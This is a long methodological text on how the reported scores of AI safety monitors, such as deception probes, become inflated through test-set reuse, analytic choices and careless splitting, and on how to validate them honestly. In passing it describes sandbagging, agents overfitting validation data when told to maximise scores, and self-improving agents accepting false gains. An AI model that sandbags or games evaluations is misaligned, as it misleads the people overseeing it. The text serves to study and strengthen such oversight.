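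Even with better algorithms, a test set can accurately answer only a limited number of questions from an analyst who is trying to overfit. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proved that no computationally efficient algorithm with *n* examples can stay accurate over slightly more than *n*³ adaptive questions, assuming that standard cryptography is possible. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered the limit to about *n*², which nearly matches what efficient private algorithms can achieve. If the questions are fixed in advance, the number that can be answered accurately can be exponential in *n*.

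Both proofs construct an analyst who works out which examples are in the hidden sample. The technique comes from tracing leaked films, where a studio watermarks each customer's copy. The analyst's questions act as watermarks, and accurate answers gradually reveal the sample. Once the analyst has identified nearly all of it, they can easily ask a question on which the sample is unrepresentative.

For 200 examples, *n*² is 40,000, but it is not safe to assume that the test set can answer that many questions. The theorems describe how the limit grows with *n* but leave out constants, and the simple voting attack needs only 100 questions. The theorems also concern an analyst who knows the true distribution and tries to defeat the algorithm, which is a poor description of most people who build monitors.

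### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt avoided these limits by accurately estimating only the best score so far, which is all a leaderboard needs, instead of the score of every submission. Their Ladder algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a step size η, and it rounds the published score to the nearest multiple of η. With a step size of 0.01 and a best error rate of 0.20, a submission with an error rate of 0.195 leaves the leaderboard at 0.20, and one with 0.184 changes it to 0.18.

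The score on the board can improve at most about 1/η times. This limits the number of histories a contestant could see, so the bound for a fixed list applies to all the submissions those histories could lead to. With *k* submissions, the error is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), whereas it can grow with √*k* if every score is published, as is usual. Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can do better than order (log *k*/*n*)^(1/2). On real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition platform, the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's.

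The Ladder also needs large samples. With 32 submissions and 200 examples, the best choice of η gives an error bound of about 0.54. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets contestants severely overfit the Ladder when the sample is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the sample must grow in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant controls.

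A stricter version gives margins that are wide but still informative. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tell the analyst only whether each submission beat the previous best, and stop after 50 submissions or seven improvements. For 200 examples, their formula gives a 95% margin of 12 percentage points for the first submission and 24 for the seventh improvement.

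Reporting several scores weakens this protection, because a submission can be the best in many different ways. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved that the sample size needed to track the best submission under any weighting of the scores grows, in the worst case, exponentially with the number of scores until it reaches order √*k*. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with a version of the voting trick. Each submission used a random rule to choose which of two models answered each question, and a final submission combined the rules that had done well.

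When the benchmark revealed the overall score only when it set a new record, the final submission came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials. The rate was 95.2% when the benchmark revealed the separate task scores of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks. Papers on monitors commonly report several measures on several datasets, which gives a builder this more detailed kind of feedback. But the trials used a deliberate attack with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such failures.

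### What happened to heavily used benchmarks

In practice, researchers seem to overfit much less than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for the ImageNet image benchmark by repeating the original collection procedure. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new images, and by 3% to 15% on a similar replacement for CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and accuracy on the new images rose almost linearly with accuracy on the old ones. If the progress on the old test set had come from years of reuse, the leading models should have lost their lead. Researchers therefore attribute most of the drop to slight differences between the old and new images.

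Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared two rankings from each of over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants could check their entries against the public ranking throughout the competition, while the final ranking used separate data that nobody had been scored on. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Towards impactful challenges* (2023) describes one exception, a contestant who set up a program to resubmit slightly altered entries five times a day. He came first on the public ranking and seventh on the final one.

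Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models. In each run, they drew 30 random combinations of settings and measured the selection penalty, which is the best test score minus the test score of the combination chosen on validation data. For each of three benchmarks, the table gives the range of average penalties across eight models.

| Benchmark | Penalty, in percentage points | Runs with no penalty |
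|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.08 to 0.18 | 48.3% |
| MNIST-1D (digits as signals) | 0.72 to 1.56 | 41.2% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.99 to 1.58 | 12.9% |

The eight models kept the same ranking on the first two benchmarks, and on MRPC one neighbouring pair swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set if they report doing so. However, they drew all 30 combinations independently of the scores, so their experiment does not cover the adaptive process. They acknowledge that manual tuning could produce larger gaps. The rankings were also stable because every model had the same amount of tuning, which is often untrue when researchers compare their own monitor with somebody else's.

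Bertran and colleagues studied an adaptive process in which Claude models acted as researchers on eight machine learning tasks. The models revised their training code for up to several hundred rounds after seeing validation scores. Scores on a hidden holdout stayed close to the validation scores throughout, but the models overfit when they could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. The validation score improved at 102 points, and at 38 of these it was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

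*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) found more cause for concern with agents that improve themselves by repeatedly using one benchmark. One existing method accepted 71 changes that were not real improvements, even with 10,000 evaluation examples. The proposed alternative, REUSE, kept the difference between measured and true performance within one standard error of zero.

### Why small safety datasets may fare worse

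Researchers have proposed several reasons why benchmarks remain reliable after so much reuse, and Bertran and colleagues review most of them. Some of these reasons don't apply to a monitor tested on 200 examples, 38 of them positive.

Size protects large benchmarks. In the voting attack, the inflation depends on *k*/*n*, the ratio of submissions to test examples, so 100 submissions raise the score to 71% on a test set of 200 examples but to only 53% on one of 10,000. The validation sets that Bertran and colleagues gave their agents had at least 5,000 examples, or 5 million tokens of text.

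A reused test set is also easier to overfit when it has fewer categories, and two is the easiest case. In a test with 1,000 categories, an analyst who learns that a guess is wrong still has 999 possibilities left. Most monitors choose between harmful and harmless, so a wrong guess reveals the right answer.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers protect themselves by responding mainly to convincing improvements, which has the same effect as the Ladder. Convincing improvements are hard to recognize in a test set with 38 positives. Each additional positive caught raises the true positive rate by 2.6 percentage points. Catching three more raises it by 8 points, which looks convincing but is only one standard error for a monitor that catches about half of them.

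Another explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes, as probes at neighbouring layers probably do, so a builder learns little more from testing many of them than from testing a few. Their mistakes are less likely to be similar when the builder switches between probes, language-model judges and very different training data.

Bertran and colleagues favour the explanation that successful strategies can be described in a few words, which can't contain much information about individual test examples. To test this, they had one agent summarise a successful strategy in at most 32 tokens and another rebuild the model from the summary without seeing the validation set. The second agent matched the first within 5% at 38 of 41 points. When agents had overfitted by exploiting the validation examples, even 128 tokens were not enough to reproduce their inflated scores.

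For a monitor, this protection depends on what the builder tunes. A layer number and a token position make a short description. With 320 combinations and 200 examples, the bound for a fixed list is 15 percentage points. It holds even if the builder searched adaptively, because the result must be one of the 320. A prompt can be much longer. For any text of up to 32 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, Bertran and colleagues' bound is 6 points with 50,000 examples but 98 points with 200. That bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, so it is too high for sensible prompts. But optimised prompts can run to hundreds of words, and a builder who writes them while reading the monitor's mistakes can include details of particular test examples.

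All this evidence concerns selection optimism and not the target-information advantage, because the public and final data in a Kaggle competition are meant to be alike, as are the two test sets in each of the other studies. The ImageNet study suggests that a change in the data matters more than reuse. The researchers tried to reproduce the original data exactly, but small unintended differences still lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

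### Benchmarks that many groups share

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents both kinds of inflation on Chatbot Arena, a ranking of language models based on users' votes. A few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Readers could not correct for this selection optimism because they didn't know about the other 26 versions.

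Some companies also had more access to Arena data than others. The study estimates that even limited additional data could improve performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test drawn from the same distribution. This is a target-information advantage, since the model does become better at pleasing Arena users, though not necessarily at anything else.

Private test sets also become less reliable if enough people receive scores on them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) notes that the ARC Prize, a competition of abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

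Safety researchers share datasets too. Cooney and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues both rebuilt probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published. If a team adopts the layer that worked best in an earlier study and tests it on the same data, it benefits from the earlier search even if it tried only one layer. The number of attempts should then include those in the earlier papers, but nobody has kept count. Nobody seems to have repeated the Kaggle comparison for a shared deception or sabotage benchmark either, which would require a second set of examples on which no monitor had yet been scored.

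## Analytic choices that never appear in the paper

A builder who runs only one analysis can still report an inflated score. Suppose the builder looks at a few lies, notices that the probe's token scores jump near the end of each reply, decides to average only the last few tokens, and computes a single AUROC. If the scores had jumped at the start of the replies, the builder would have averaged the first few tokens instead, and both decisions would have seemed sensible. The choice of analysis depended on the data, but the paper will probably mention only the rule that the builder used.

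### How a single analysis can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, made this argument about psychology experiments. It has five steps:

1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no real effect. It therefore depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.
2. A research hypothesis is usually vaguer than a statistical test, so many different tests could support it.
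3. Researchers settle some details of the test after seeing the data, such as which cases to exclude or which groups to compare.
4. With other data, they would have settled those details differently, and that test could also have come out significant.
5. The chance of a significant result when there is no effect is therefore higher than the p-value suggests, although the researcher ran only one test.

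One of their examples is a study reporting that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. A difference in red alone, or in pink alone, would also have fit the theory. The study compared days 6–14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7–14 with days 17–25. Each team could defend its choice of days by citing earlier research.

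This differs from p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many tests and reports the best result. It also differs from the repeated testing described in the previous section, in which a builder designs each new monitor after seeing the previous one's test score.

| Practice | Scores the researcher computes | What determines the reported analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | One | A decision made before seeing the data |
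| Forking paths | One | Patterns noticed in the data |
| P-hacking | Many | The best result |
| Repeated testing | Many, in sequence | Earlier scores on the same data |

Asking researchers how many analyses they tried will therefore not reveal a forking path, because they can truthfully answer that they tried only one. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), Gelman responds to researchers who make this defense by saying that the problem exists whenever the data influenced the analysis.

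A researcher might insist that different data would not have changed the analysis. Gelman and Loken find this implausible unless the researcher wrote down the plan beforehand, since teams studying the same topic make different choices. They are more sympathetic to a researcher who admits that the analysis would have changed but argues that a paper should report what the data showed. This position is reasonable, but the researcher must then give up the p-value, which assumes a fixed procedure.

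Gelman and Loken's argument about p-values also applies to the AUROCs that papers on monitors usually report, because a test score is an unbiased estimate of performance on new data only if the test data did not influence the analysis. They add that the problem is small when the real differences and the samples are large. A few choices influenced by the test data are unlikely to explain an AUROC of 0.98 on thousands of independent examples, but they could easily produce an AUROC of 0.60 on 38 positives.

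### False positives from four ordinary choices

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call these open choices "researcher degrees of freedom". To measure how often such flexibility produces false positives, they simulated experiments with no real effect and 20 observations per condition, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant at the 5% level.

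| Choice left open | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Use either of two related outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% |
| Control for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two, or the trend across all three | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The combined rate is much higher than the roughly 35% expected if the four choices had acted separately, because their options multiply. Two sample sizes, three outcomes, three ways of handling gender and four comparisons allow up to 72 analyses.

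These rates apply to a researcher who tries every option. They are best read as upper limits for one who takes a single path through the same choices, because choosing that path by looking at the data is a less reliable way to find a significant result than running all the tests.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment in which students listened to one of two songs. According to their birth dates, those who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than the others (p = 0.040). The analysis controlled for the age of each student's father, and without that control the p-value was 0.33. The first version of the report, in which every statement was true, also left out a third song and many other questions the students had answered.

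### Forks in a monitor study

The builder of a monitor faces similar choices, such as which tokens to average. The revised version of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan et al., 2026), a study of 2,000 probes, averages over all the reply's tokens except the last five. Other probes described earlier read only the final token, or the marker that ends the reply. Each rule has a plausible rationale, so a builder could defend almost any of them after seeing the results.

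Another choice is which examples to drop as mislabelled. Von Klinski and colleagues began with 1,630 questions for their role-playing characters and kept 1,486 after checking by hand and balancing the answers. They reviewed the whole collection, which is the safe approach. If a builder rechecks only the examples the monitor got wrong, the score rises even when every label removed is bad. Suppose a monitor is right on 140 of 200 examples, and 20 of the 200 have meaningless labels, which the monitor matches half the time. Removing all 20 leaves 130 correct out of 180, or 72.2%. Removing only the 10 that counted as errors leaves 140 correct out of 190, or 73.7%, which is 1.5 points higher.

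The builder must also decide which data are in scope. The *AgentDecept* probe for false claims caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a 2% false positive rate. When Zhang and colleagues also counted concealment and evasive answers as deception, a combined detector caught 35.9%. They published both results, but a paper that reported only the first could still have described it as deception detection.

Researchers can also narrow a study's scope by leaving out models. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) re-examines studies that use probes to measure whether models recognise tests. One of them, by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), left the Qwen models out of its main analysis because the small ones scored unusually high, and cited reports that those models had seen benchmark data in training. That explanation may be right, but when Noël measured four Qwen models with 36 pairs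 of prompts, the small models outscored the large ones with 18 of the 36. With another prompt, the researchers might have seen no reason to exclude the Qwen models.

The choice of headline metric can make the same probe look useful or nearly worthless. On deception data unlike its training data, the best of five probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* had an AUROC of 0.722, which suggests a modest signal. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 7.5% of the deceptive examples. The metric also affects the ranking. The probe with the second-highest AUROC, 0.696, caught 3.3% at that rate, less than the 5.5% caught by a probe with an AUROC of 0.685.

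Some choices often go unreported because they seem too minor to mention. Noël wrote 12 versions of one published procedure, all consistent with its description, that differed in details such as whether to count tokens containing only spaces, whether to shorten long prompts and how to encode line breaks. These details accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other factor and roughly ten times as much as the differences between models. The exact percentage is uncertain because the estimate comes from only four models of one family.

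### Which way the score points

A builder also decides whether a high score means lying or honesty. This looks too trivial to be a setting, but a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 becomes a probe with an AUROC of 0.7 if the builder reverses it. A builder who decides after seeing the result reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, which equals

0.5 + |AUROC − 0.5|

The higher AUROC of a probe's two directions can never be below 0.5, and it equals 0.5 only when both directions score exactly 0.5. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard error. With 100 positives and 100 negatives, the standard error is 0.041, so the better direction of a useless probe scores 0.533 on average. With 38 positives and 75 negatives, it scores 0.546. Picking the better of two independent useless probes inflates the score less, to 0.523 and 0.533 respectively, because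 both can score below 0.5. The two directions of one probe have exactly opposite errors, so one always scores at least 0.5. If the builder also picks the best of 32 independent layers, the expected score for useless probes with 100 examples of each class rises from 0.585 to about 0.60.

Software can make this choice without the researcher noticing. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) points out that pROC, a widely available program for computing AUROCs, by default sets the direction of the score from the medians of the two groups. If a method ranks the examples backwards, the program reverses the score and returns 1 minus the correct AUROC.

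Besides luck in the sample, another problem is that a probe may point in opposite directions on different kinds of deception. For example, von Klinski and colleagues say that the yes/no probe from the comparison of layers points the reverse of the way one would expect, and that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose that direction because of their results. The probe scored 0.196 on the new data with role-playing characters, and would have scored 0.804 with its direction reversed.

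Reversing the probe's direction on every test would not have fixed it, however. The probe's scores on the five tests ranged from 0.000 to 0.956 and averaged 0.49, and reversing it would have raised the average only to 0.51. But a researcher who chose the direction separately for each test would report an average of 0.81. Most of these test sets are too large for luck to explain scores so far from 0.5, so the gain would come almost entirely from knowing the target labels. The operator of a deployed monitor has to choose one direction before knowing which kind of lie will occur.

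Noël studied a measure with this reversal built in: the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5, in either direction, at any layer. To find out what a meaningless probe would score, Noël scrambled the labels used to compute the probe's direction. Across four models, the scrambled probes' average scores were between 70% and 116% of the published values. One class of test prompts consists of multiple-choice questions and the other of real user requests, and these look so different that almost any direction will partly separate them. The right baseline for such a measure is therefore the score of a scrambled probe, not zero.

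### An experiment on token averaging

A 2026 experiment shows how the choice of tokens can reverse a conclusion. The researcher trained probes on role-played lies and tested them on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers to seem less capable. On five models, the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes mostly ranked the replies backwards. One possible reason was that the role-play replies were free dialogue while the sandbagging replies followed a rigid multiple-choice layout, and averaging over a whole reply might pick up the layout.

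To test this, the researcher replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence stating the same answer, and kept the original label. One probe averaged over the whole reply, and another, trained separately, averaged over its last four tokens. The researcher chose the number four on exploratory data, froze the protocol, and then ran the test on a Llama model that had played no part in designing it. The 912 examples gave these AUROCs:

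| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. A researcher who averaged over the whole reply would conclude that removing the layout helps the probe, while one who used the last four tokens would conclude that it hurts, and either could truthfully report having run only one analysis.

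Freezing the protocol makes it unlikely that the researcher found this difference by searching for it. When the researcher later corrected an error in how the code formatted some training replies, the difference was still 0.395. But the fixed sentence also removed the model's reasoning, so the experiment does not show that layout caused the original failure. The held-out model belongs to the same family as one of the exploratory models. The fixed sentence had almost no effect on a Gemma model with whole-reply averaging. Neither rule produced a working detector, since both probes scored below 0.5 on the fixed sentences.

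### Running every defensible analysis

If several analyses are equally defensible, a researcher can run all of them and show the spread. Steegen et al. (2016) call this a multiverse analysis. They applied it to the study that had used days 7–14 and 17–25 and had reported that fertility affects single women's religious and political views differently from those of women in relationships. For the first of its two experiments, they listed five ways to define high fertility, two ways to estimate the next cycle, three ways to classify relationships, three options for excluding women based on cycle length, and two based on how sure the women were of their dates. These give 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, of which 120 were consistent. The effect on religiosity was significant in 7 of the 120, although the published analysis had given p = 0.012.

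A multiverse for a deception probe could cross three choices:

- Four poolings: the mean over all reply tokens, the mean without the last five, the highest token score, and the last token.
- Three label filters: keep every example, drop those on which two labellers disagree, and keep only those where a separate check shows that the model knew the truth.
- Five layers, spread from 30% to 70% of the model's depth.

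This makes 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 AUROCs. Suppose they range from 0.52 to 0.84, with a median of 0.66. A paper that reported only the 0.84 would be accurate but misleading. To see which choice matters, the researcher can average the AUROCs for each option over the other choices. If the 15 analyses that use the last token average 0.79 and the other 45 average 0.62, the result depends mainly on pooling, and a reader should ask why the last token is the right choice. Choosing the last token because of this result would be oracle selection, so researchers can use the multiverse to see how fragile a score is, but not to get a better one.

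Noël's 36 prompt pairs form a multiverse of this kind. They cross six ways of telling a model that it is being tested with six ways of suggesting ordinary use. For each pair, Noël calculated the correlation between model size and the probe's score across four Qwen models. The correlation was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and ranged from −0.988 to +0.939. Two published studies had reported correlations of opposite sign, and both fall within that range. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each pair gave a similar trend on separate halves of the test items, so noise in the items does not explain the spread.

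The main difficulty is deciding which analyses belong in the multiverse. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) describes 3,072 analyses of one study, of which only six matched the original on all four outcomes. But in about a third of the analyses, at least one statistical model could not be fitted, which suggests that some combinations of choices were never realistic alternatives. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which concerns forking paths in analyses by AI agents, cites a criticism that most multiverses include options without justification.

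Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, add that all the analyses in a multiverse must try to answer the same question. The label filters in the example above may not meet this requirement. A probe's AUROC on all false statements and its AUROC on statements the model knew to be false measure different abilities, so a gap between them doesn't only reflect uncertainty. They also warn against reading the spread of results as a probability. If 50 of 60 analyses give an AUROC above 0.6, that doesn't mean the true value has an 83% chance of being above 0.6, because the analyses share the same data and some are better than others. They recommend multiverses mainly for reflection and criticism.

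A multiverse analysis also covers only the analytic choices that somebody thought to list. *ForkSCOPE* describes a 2022 project by Breznau and colleagues in which independent teams analysed the same data. The choices the organisers could identify explained 2.6% of the variance in the results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

### Leaving room for exploration

Strict rules about analysis could stop researchers from learning anything unexpected. A builder who had to commit to every choice beforehand could not respond after seeing that a probe reacts to layout instead of lies. Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses before looking at the data, and they do not want demands for statistical purity to "strait-jacket" science.

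Simmons and colleagues give the usual reply, that researchers should explore freely but label the results as exploratory, or repeat the successful analysis exactly on new data. With the label, readers know how much weight to put on the number, and the researcher gives up only a stronger claim. Repetition can be a severe test. Gelman and Loken describe a team led by Nosek that found a large, significant link between political attitudes and perception, then repeated the experiment before publishing. The second experiment had a better than 99% chance of confirming the first estimate if that estimate was right, but it gave a p-value of 0.59.

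Repeating an analysis is easy for monitors tested on staged behaviour, because a builder can generate another batch of instructed lies or sabotage episodes. The builder must fix the pooling, exclusions, metric and direction before generating the new batch, or the repeat only adds another analytic choice. For real incidents there may be no second batch, and then labelling the analysis as exploratory is the only safeguard for readers.

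## How to choose settings and report results honestly

A builder can prevent most of this inflation by splitting the labelled data so that related examples stay together, choosing every setting on source data, freezing the monitor, and scoring it once on the target, in that order. Scoring once removes selection optimism, and keeping target labels out of the earlier steps removes the target-information advantage. An operator who will have target labels before relying on the monitor can treat them as source data, but the order stays the same.

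### Keep related examples together

Random splitting assumes that examples are independent, and staged examples rarely are. Suppose 200 replies come from 10 scenarios with 20 replies each, and the builder puts a random fifth of the replies in the test set. The chance that a given scenario has no reply in the test set is about 0.8^20, or 1%, so almost every scenario ends up on both sides of the split. A probe that has learned how a model lies about one insider trade may then appear to recognise lies in general.

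When dividing data into tuning and test sets, the builder has to keep each group of related examples together. Examples can share a behaviour, a scenario, a system prompt or a question, and the right grouping depends on what will be new in deployment. To claim that a monitor works on new prompts, the builder should split by prompt. A claim about new kinds of deception requires a split by kind of deception, even if that leaves only a few groups.

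Cooney and colleagues tuned and evaluated their detectors on separate sets of prompts and questions. Each of their instructed lies combines a trivia question with a system prompt that gives the model a reason to lie. They evaluated detectors on about 5,000 examples built from 64 honesty-inducing and 64 lie-inducing prompts. For tuning, they generated another 3,000 examples from new questions and 10 new prompts of each type, so a detector could not score higher by having settings that suited particular evaluation questions or prompts.

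The two sets still contain the same general kind of lie, so using the 3,000 examples counts as target-sample access when the probes are tested on instructed lies about trivia. The same examples are source data when the probes are tested on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, where they did much worse.

Grouping also affects how much evidence the builder has. If *n* examples come in groups of *g*, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, an average over them is about as precise as an average over

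*n* / (1 + (*g* − 1)ρ)

independent examples. The tuning set has about 150 examples per prompt, so with a correlation of only 0.1 its 3,000 examples would be worth about 190. The evaluation set has about 39 per prompt, and its 5,000 examples would be worth about 1,040. Writing more prompts therefore helps more than generating more replies to the same ones.

Contrasting pairs need the same care. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* kept both members of each pair in the same fold when it used cross-validation to choose the layer. Each of its deception pairs contains the same fact, once after an honest instruction and once after a deceptive one. If the members had been in different folds, a probe that memorised facts could have scored too low, because the copy it saw in training would have had the opposite label. Careless splitting can therefore make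 a monitor's score too low as well as too high.

Splitting a dataset into training and test sets does not remove a flaw that every example shares. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested hallucination detectors on six datasets and found that four of the datasets put both the correct and the false answer in the prompt. On one of these four, a score that only compared the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98, without reading anything inside the model. A held-out test set from the same dataset would have the same flaw, and its results would also be inflated. Builders can catch such flaws by checking whether a baseline that cannot do the monitor's job still scores well.

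### Choose settings without the target

Once the data are split, a simple rule is to pick the option that scores best on validation data and report its test score, even if another option did better on the test. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used this rule to choose between whole methods, to find out whether probes built on sparse autoencoders would help a practitioner who already had ordinary probes. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, in the hope that each number stands for one recognisable concept.

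In one study, researchers simulated a practitioner choosing among five ordinary types of probe. They tried 10 combinations of settings for each type and selected the probe with the highest validation AUROC on each of 113 datasets. Then they added autoencoder probes and selected again. An autoencoder probe was selected on 14 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. If they had selected by test score, average test performance could not have fallen, because adding options cannot lower the best test score.

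Kantamneni and colleagues did use test data in one earlier step, when they shortened a long list of autoencoders by comparing their average test scores across all the datasets. This favoured the autoencoders, so it cannot explain why they failed to help. Using layer 20 for the main experiments may have favoured the ordinary probes, which did best there. The study of safety-relevant behaviours discloses a similar bias. Each layer was chosen with a probe that uses the difference between the two classes' average activations, and logistic regression was then tested at the same layer. Researchers comparing methods should choose a layer separately for each method, using the same rule.

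Validation scores are useful only if the validation data resemble the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues dropped their rule when the two differed, for example when they trained probes on English text and tested them on another language. They reasoned that a practitioner would then use a method that had worked elsewhere, so they compared one ordinary probe with one autoencoder probe. The ordinary probe often generalised better.

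A monitor builder who expects an unfamiliar behaviour can do a little more than use a default setting if the source data contain several behaviours. To simulate meeting an unfamiliar behaviour, the builder takes each candidate setting, trains on all the behaviours but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each behaviour has been left out once. Here is an invented example with three layers.

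| Layer | Instructed lies left out | Role-play left out | Sandbagging left out | Concealment left out | Mean AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 24 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 36 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

A builder who tuned on instructed lies alone would probably pick layer 12. Layer 36 has the highest mean, and layer 24 has the best worst case. Choosing by the mean and choosing by the worst case are both defensible, so the builder must pick one rule before seeing the table. Choosing by the worst case makes sense if the monitor has to catch a behaviour that nobody can describe in advance.

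A serious weakness of leaving out behaviours is that four behaviours provide only four pieces of evidence about how a layer transfers, however many examples each contains. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's image experiments, this approach chose worse settings on average than ordinary validation did. Real scheming may also differ from the known behaviours more than those behaviours differ from each other.

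### Nested cross-validation for small datasets

A builder with few examples may be unable to spare any for a separate test set. Ordinary cross-validation uses every example for both training and scoring, but its winning score is inflated if the same folds also chose the setting. Nested cross-validation separates the two jobs:

1. Divide the data into outer folds, with related examples in the same fold.
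2. Put one outer fold aside.
3. Divide the remaining data into inner folds. For each candidate setting, train on all the inner folds but one, score on that one, and average the scores over all the inner folds.
4. Take the setting with the highest average and train a monitor with it on everything outside the outer fold.
5. Score that monitor on the outer fold.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every outer fold and average the outer scores. This average is the figure to report.
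7. To get a monitor for deployment, run the search in step 3 once on all the data and train with the winning setting.

Suppose a builder has six scenarios, makes three outer folds of two scenarios each, and compares layers 10, 20 and 30. The table shows each layer's inner-loop score and the score it would get on the outer fold.

| Outer fold | Inner AUROC, layers 10 / 20 / 30 | Layer chosen | Outer AUROC, layers 10 / 20 / 30 | Score that counts |
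|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 / 0.77 / 0.67 | 20 | 0.68 / 0.70 / 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.66 / 0.71 / 0.73 | 30 | 0.69 / 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.67 / 0.75 / 0.71 | 20 | 0.67 / 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.74 |

Ordinary cross-validation averages each layer's outer scores and reports the highest average, which is 0.75 for layer 20. The nested estimate is (0.70 + 0.66 + 0.74)/3, or 0.70. Layer 30 would have scored 0.78 on the first fold, but the other two folds gave no reason to choose it. A builder who hadn't yet seen the first fold's scenarios would therefore have used layer 20 and scored 0.70 on them.

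The 0.70 estimates the performance of the whole procedure of searching and training, not of layer 20 in particular. It is slightly pessimistic because each of the three monitors is trained on only two-thirds of the data. The builder should also report that the search picked different layers in different folds, since this shows how weakly the data determine the choice of layer.

Every step that uses labels has to happen inside the loop. This includes dropping mislabelled examples, deciding which direction means lying, setting a threshold that depends on harmful examples, and rewriting a prompt after reading the monitor's mistakes. With five outer folds, four inner folds and 320 settings, the inner loop needs 6,400 fits, which is practical for linear probes on saved activations. Someone who tunes prompts by hand can hardly use the method, because they would have to forget the examples from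 one fold before starting the next.

If all the folds contain the same behaviour, nested cross-validation removes only the inflation that comes from picking settings that scored well by chance. A builder with data on several behaviours can make each one an outer fold and choose settings by holding out the remaining behaviours in turn in the inner loop. The average outer score then estimates performance on an unseen behaviour, although the estimate will be rough with only four or five behaviours.

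With larger datasets, a single held-out test set can replace the outer loop of nested cross-validation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, for example, set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing and used fivefold cross-validation on the rest to choose among four penalty strengths for their logistic probes.

### Freeze the monitor and test it once

Before opening the test set, the builder should fix every choice that could change the result. For a probe, these choices are the layer, the tokens, the weights, the threshold and the direction of the score. For a language-model judge, they also include the exact prompt and model version. The builder should also decide in advance which examples to exclude, which metric is the main one and what result would count as failure.

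Preregistration means depositing a dated copy of such a plan where others can check it later. Monitor builders can go further than most experimenters by also depositing the finished program. If they want to keep the program private, they can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the files. Neither step proves that the builder had not already seen the test data, so both work best when the test examples do not exist yet or somebody else holds them.

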